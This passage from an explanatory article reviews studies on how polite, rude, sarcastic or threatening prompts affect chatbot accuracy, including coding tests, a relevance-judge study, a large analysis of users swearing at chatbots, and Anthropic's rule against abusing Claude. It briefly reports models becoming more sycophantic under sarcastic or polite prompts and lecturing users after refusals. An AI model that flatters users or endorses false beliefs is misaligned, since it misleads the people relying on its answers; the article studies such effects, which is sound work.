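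Positive and negative framings got almost the same results. The difference was 0.04 points, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.42, so any overall advantage for either is smaller than half a point. With both framings, the models scored 1.3 to 1.4 points lower than with neutral prompts, where they got 88.9% right, but these losses narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

Equal results for praise and threats don't quite rule out both theories, since praise could do harm through sycophancy and threats could do the same amount of harm through stress. The researchers therefore added an irrelevant but unemotional distractor, and the result pointed to distraction as the cause. They added it only after seeing the main result, so this test is exploratory. Still, distraction is the simpler explanation, and it would also explain why unrelated personal details caused trouble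 in the experiments by Akpinar and colleagues.

Angry prefixes had about as little effect in a Harvard study of open models. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put one short emotional sentence before questions from six benchmarks. Some sentences were mildly rude, such as the angry "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, anger lowered the scores of DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 by less than half a point and GPT-OSS's score by 1.8 points. On medical questions, "I am extremely angry" lowered scores only slightly more than "I am angry".

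In the same study, rewording the question mattered more than adding an emotional sentence to it. When the researchers paraphrased the mathematics problems in an angry style, the four models' scores fell by 1.6 to 2.5 points. Happy paraphrases lowered them by 1.3 to 2.7 points, so the drop came from the rewording, whatever the mood. Added sentences changed scores most on questions about social situations, where an emotional remark might seem relevant to the answer, but the same emotion helped some models and hurt others.

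### When rudeness makes a model stricter

Exam scores don't measure every effect of tone. Many companies now use chat models as judges, for instance to rate how relevant a web page is to a search. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rate the relevance of up to 3,498 query-passage pairs from 0 to 3. They gave the same instructions at five levels of politeness, with three wordings for each level to reduce the influence of any single phrase.

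They measured how well each model agreed with human assessors using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For seven of the eight models, rudeness changed κ by less than 0.03. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose κ rose from 0.43 to about 0.48 with rude prompts and rose just as much with extremely deferential ones.

Zhang and Li's explanation is that tone changed how strict the model was. With neutral prompts, DeepSeek rated passages 0.54 points higher on average than people did. Both extremes made it stricter, which brought it closer to the human ratings. If Δ is how much more generous the model is than people and D is the shift that tone causes, then the change in its distance from the human average is

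change = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

With a Δ of 0.54 and a D of −0.2, the distance shrinks by 0.2. For a judge that started out too strict, with a Δ of −0.54, the same shift would increase the distance by 0.2. A rude prompt could therefore seem to improve one model and worsen another without changing how well either can tell a relevant passage from an irrelevant one. Across the seven models that don't reason before answering, agreement tended to rise where this formula predicted it would (correlation −0.68, p = 0.019).

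They suggest that this could reconcile the Waseda and Penn State results. That seems doubtful, because a model can't be strict or lenient about a multiple-choice question with one correct letter. The idea is more useful as a warning about studies in which an AI judge scores the quality of replies.

The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, does reason before answering. With rude prompts it used 120% more reasoning tokens than with neutral ones, even though one of the rude wordings was "Don't waste my time with explanations". It also agreed with people slightly less. This is only one model on one task, but it is a reason not to judge a reasoning model's effort by the length of its visible reply.

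### Pressure and sarcasm in coding

Many of the complaints about worse answers come from programmers, and writing code leaves a model more freedom than answering exam questions does. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prompted five open-weight models using eight tactics that people use to influence coworkers, such as flattery, offers of exchange and pressure. Across about 180,000 pieces of generated code, pressure, especially urgency, was associated with less correct and less secure code.

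The researchers favor a version of the imitation explanation, in which forceful demands in human writing tend to precede short replies that stick to the task. But pressure is different from hostility, and a polite user with a deadline might send much the same prompt.

Jagannathan and Mirchandani (2026), in *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior*, also measured sycophancy, which few tests of tone do. They gave coding tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and CodeGemma in five tones. Neutral prompts earned the highest average correctness score, 5.88 on a scale from 1 to 10. Sarcasm lowered correctness by 9.0% and raised sycophancy by 82.5%. Politeness lowered correctness by 4.7% and raised sycophancy by 36.4%. Threats lowered correctness by only 1.5%, less than a tenth of a point, but made the models 52.9% more defensive.

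The tone that raised sycophancy more also lowered correctness more, as the sycophancy explanation predicts. But politeness did more harm than threats, and most users who blame sycophancy believe the opposite. Two tones are also too few to establish a link between sycophancy and correctness. Sarcasm may lower correctness simply because a sarcastic user writes the opposite of what they mean, and a model that takes the message literally will write the wrong code.

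## Hostility in long and real conversations

Most tests of tone put one rude sentence before a new question. In ordinary use, insults tend to come later, after the user has corrected the model and it has failed a second or third time. The model's input for each reply includes the earlier conversation, so by then it contains several of the model's own mistakes as well as the insult. The task may also be too hard for the model, however the user phrases the request.

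People also get less polite as a conversation goes on. Mehta and colleagues describe a 1,684-person experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues in which politeness declined faster in conversations with an AI than in conversations between people. Rude messages are therefore probably more common late in a conversation, even when nothing has gone wrong.

### Rude and polite histories

Mehta and colleagues tried to separate the tone of a prompt from the tone of the conversation before it. They had a language model draft prompts on 20 subjects, and people fluent in each language revised them. The result is PLUM, a public collection of 1,500 prompts, with 100 of each of five kinds in English, Hindi and Spanish. For a question about quantum entanglement, the five kinds are:

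- **Friendly:** "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?"
- **Deferential:** "I am sorry to bother you", followed by the question
- **Challenging:** "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it."
- **Condescending:** "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway."
- **Direct:** "Explain quantum entanglement."

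The rude prompts contain everyday rudeness, without slurs or threats. Each prompt went to Gemini Pro, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3 under three conditions: with no earlier conversation, after a series of polite prompts, and after a series of rude ones. This produced 22,500 replies, which software scored from 0 to 1. The table shows average scores across the five models, calculated from the published results for each.

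| | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of prompt** | | | |
| Friendly | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Deferential | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Challenging | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Condescending | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
| Direct | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |
| **Earlier conversation** | | | |
| None | 0.595 | 0.506 | 0.535 |
| Polite | 0.627 | 0.531 | 0.548 |
| Rude | 0.594 | 0.527 | 0.545 |

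In English, the kind of prompt made no significant difference, and friendly prompts had the lowest average score. But the earlier conversation accounted for 11.1% of the variation in scores (p = 0.019), and replies after a polite history scored about 0.03 higher than replies after a rude one. Replies after a rude history scored almost exactly the same as replies with no history, so it would be more accurate to say that a polite history helped than to conclude, as Mehta and colleagues do, that a hostile start does lasting damage.

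In Spanish, by contrast, both kinds of rude prompt scored significantly higher than the friendly ones, which the researchers attribute to Spanish norms of direct speech. The kind of prompt accounted for 24.5% of the variation in Spanish, the strongest effect in the study. In Hindi, neither the prompt nor the history had a significant effect.

According to the paper's abstract, politeness led to improvements of up to 11%. But scores were about that much higher after a polite history than after a rude one in only two of the 15 combinations of model and language: Llama 3 in English (0.639 versus 0.578) and DeepSeek in Spanish (0.620 versus 0.559). Claude's Spanish replies scored 7% higher after a rude history than after a polite one.

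Mehta and colleagues' statistics give little support for the "conversational inertia" they also describe, in which a polite prompt does little to help once a conversation has turned rude. Polite prompts didn't reliably help in English after any kind of history, and the effect of the prompt did not depend on what came before (p = 0.954).

### What the eight scores leave out

Each score in the table is an average of eight others:

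1. **Coherence:** how similar each sentence is in meaning to the next.
2. **Clarity:** the share of sentences that a grammar classifier accepts.
3. **Depth:** how widely the reply's words spread over different topics.
4. **Responsiveness:** how well the reply fits the prompt, according to a classifier trained to detect agreement and contradiction between texts.
5. **Context retention:** how similar the reply is to the user's earlier questions.
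6. **Toxicity:** the absence of offensive language.
7. **Conciseness:** the number of distinct ideas per token.
8. **Readability:** short sentences and short words.

None of these scores measures whether the reply is true, so a fluent, friendly and completely wrong account of quantum entanglement could outscore a correct one. They also can't detect sycophancy, because they don't measure whether the model endorses a false belief.

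Context retention is a particular problem for judging hostility because a calm, helpful reply resembles the earlier questions less if they were full of taunts than if they were polite, and it loses marks for that. The researchers report that a rude history mainly reduced context retention and clarity. Since the overall score averages eight numbers, a fall of 0.24 in context retention alone would produce the whole 0.03 gap between polite and rude histories. The drop in clarity suggests that context retention wasn't the entire cause, but some of the apparent harm may come from models that didn't return the insults.

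Elsweiler and colleagues came closer to measuring usefulness by counting the pieces of information in replies about cooking. According to Mehta and colleagues' summary, Elsweiler's team simulated 18,000 conversations between three open-weight assistants and language models playing users. Impolite users got wordy replies that conveyed information less efficiently. This contradicts the common complaint that rudeness makes answers shorter, though most people would also consider an answer padded with apologies worse.

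Neither experiment reproduces how real users turn rude, because the researchers fixed the tone in advance. The simulated anger therefore did not depend on how well the model was doing.

### Swearing in eight million messages

The largest source on real anger at chatbots is an analysis of 8 million messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. Searchable, a commercial analytics company, released it in November 2026. In *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, an article that quotes the company, the local radio station NEWStalk 870 reports that 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory and that a third of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot at least once.

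Press coverage treated the analysis as evidence that insulting a chatbot worsens its answers. Caddy (2026), in *Stop swearing at ChatGPT*, wrote that the research suggested rudeness "could be making its answers worse". A Ukrainian news outlet went further and said the research had proved a direct effect on accuracy.

The outlets disagree about what the central figures measure. 葉's *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that 24% of problems were solved when the user was insulting and 35% otherwise. The Ukrainian article, 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, uses the same two numbers for something else. It cites TechRadar, which had covered the analysis in Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026), and quotes a head of content and a digital PR lead, who both apparently work for Searchable.

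| By the end of the conversation | Complaints with swearing | Calm, clear corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 31% | 41% |
| Left unfixed | 35% | 24% |
| Neither (the remainder) | 34% | 35% |

The second version is more likely to be right because it comes from a direct quotation and accounts for all four numbers. The first looks like a mix-up between problems solved and problems left unsolved. In both versions, users who swore were about ten percentage points less likely to get their problem solved.

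The news reports don't explain how Searchable decided that a problem was settled. With 8 million messages, a program probably judged this from the conversation, where the clearest sign of success is a user writing something like "thanks, that works". Someone who has been swearing at the model may be more likely to take a working answer and leave without saying so. If so, some successes would end up in the last row of the table or among the failures.

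### How the gap could arise without any effect of tone

Of the hostile messages, 52% came after the model had failed to follow an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after it had refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user. Users therefore mostly insult models that are already doing badly, and such models are less likely to fix the problem next time.

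An invented example shows how large a gap this can create. Suppose users complain about 1,000 easy problems and 1,000 hard ones. The model eventually fixes 53% of the easy problems and 22% of the hard ones, whether or not users insult it. But hard problems are more frustrating, so users insult the model in 500 of the hard cases and only 200 of the easy ones.

| | Easy problems fixed | Hard problems fixed | Overall |
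|---|---|---|---|
| User swore | 106 of 200 | 110 of 500 | 216 of 700 (31%) |
| User stayed calm | 424 of 800 | 110 of 500 | 534 of 1,300 (41%) |

This example reproduces Searchable's quoted figures exactly, even though tone has no effect in it. The same pattern of swearing also gives the other version of the figures, 24% and 35%, if the model fixes 48% of easy problems and 14% of hard ones.

The example shows that we'd expect to see this gap whether or not swearing does harm. Searchable could learn more from the same messages by comparing complaints about the same kind of failure after the same number of failed attempts, and seeing how much of the gap is left.

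The two groups of complaints probably also differed in content. 24 Канал's quotation compares complaints with swearing to corrections that were both calm and clear. A user who writes that the dates in column C are in American format identifies what to fix, unlike one who writes only that the spreadsheet is garbage. If calm users tend to explain more, they'll get more problems fixed, but an equally precise user who swears might do just as well. Huang and Zhang's controlled test of pushback had a similar limitation, since its insults contained less information than its polite objections.

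Refusals probably explain less of the gap. A model that declined a request for safety reasons will usually keep declining it. But even if the 8% of hostile messages that followed refusals or lectures all ended unresolved, excluding them would raise the success rate for users who swore only from 31% to about 34%.

A better method is available for chat models that isn't available for human helpers, which is to replay the conversation. A researcher could take real conversations up to the point of an angry complaint, make a copy with the swearing removed and everything else intact, and have the same model answer both versions several times. Then

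effect of the insult = share fixed with the original complaint − share fixed with the edited one

Both versions contain the same task and the same earlier failures, so neither the task nor the failures could explain a difference in the answers. The researcher would have to check the answers directly instead of relying on how the user reacted. This comparison would extend the controlled tests of tone prefixes to the situation users complain about.

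### Why long conversations go wrong

Even a polite user may get worse answers as a conversation goes on. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations across six kinds of task, models did 39% worse on average when they got the instructions in pieces than when they got them all at once. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

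The loss came mostly from inconsistency. A model's best attempts were only a little worse in a long conversation, but its results varied much more from one attempt to the next. Models guessed at details the user hadn't given yet, attempted a full solution too early, and then built on that attempt after later messages contradicted it. Giving the model all the pieces in one message removed most of the loss, so the difficulty of understanding a split instruction doesn't fully explain it.

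None of this required hostility. It also fits the imitation explanation, because a wrong answer that stays in the conversation becomes part of the text the model continues. After three failed answers, another failure would seem to be a natural continuation.

If answers get worse and swearing gets more common with each turn, the two will be linked in any collection of real messages. Suppose 1,000 users complain about a first answer, and the model fixes 40% of the problems. The other 600 complain again, and it fixes 30% of theirs. The remaining 420 complain a third time, and it fixes 20%. Suppose swearing has no effect on the answers, and appears in 10% of first complaints, 30% of second ones and 50% of third ones. The model then fixes the problem after 28% of complaints with swearing (136 of 490) and 35% of those without (528 of 1,530).

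In real data, the success rate may instead fall because easy problems get fixed first, so the problems that remain after two complaints are harder than average. Restarting helps distinguish this from an effect of the conversation itself. If a user opens a new conversation, restates the task with everything learned so far, and the model succeeds, the old conversation was probably hurting its performance. If the model fails again, the task is probably too hard for it. A single success could be luck, so a proper test would need many restarts.

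In its article, NEWStalk 870 advises users to start a new chat when a conversation goes in circles, leave out any preamble, whether polite or rude, and tell the model exactly what went wrong. These three tips apparently come from Searchable. None of them is to be polite, although the station lists them under a heading that being polite gets results.

Starting a new chat removes the insult along with the rest of the conversation, so an angry user who then gets a better answer may credit calming down. To test this, a researcher would also have to restart stuck conversations in which the user had stayed polite. If those improve just as much, the insult wasn't what had made the answers worse.

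### Anthropic's rule against abusing Claude

A new Anthropic rule for Claude prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". 葉 reports that the company announced the rule on October 8, 2026, and that it took effect on November 12. News reports on Searchable's analysis often also mentioned the rule, so readers could easily assume that Anthropic was trying to protect the quality of answers.

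That wording is narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Caswell (2026), in *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*, linked the rule to the one in three Americans who swear at chatbots and warned that they "could be in for a surprise". NEWStalk 870 told listeners that Anthropic was warning users not to swear. But Searchable's one-in-three figure includes people who swore at a chatbot only once in a year, perhaps after it deleted their work. Swearing once is not sustained, and the person might dispute that it was needless.

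The rule's wording covers how people treat the model and doesn't mention its answers. Chris Donnelly, chief executive of Searchable, made the argument about quality. He welcomed the rule because he thought it should give users a better experience with chatbots and discourage contempt that could spread to how people treat each other.

In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its own chat apps, in rare cases where a user was persistently abusive or kept making harmful requests. The company described this mainly as part of its exploratory work on the possible welfare of AI systems, and said it was also relevant to alignment and safeguards. It did not cite improving answers as a reason. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but considered the feature a precaution with little downside in case it does. In tests before release,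 Claude Opus 4 had shown what Anthropic called apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations when it could.

Claude is supposed to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. The user then gets no more answers in that conversation, which is the same kind of loss as a refusal. But they can immediately start a new conversation or edit an earlier message, which also removes any failed attempts after it.
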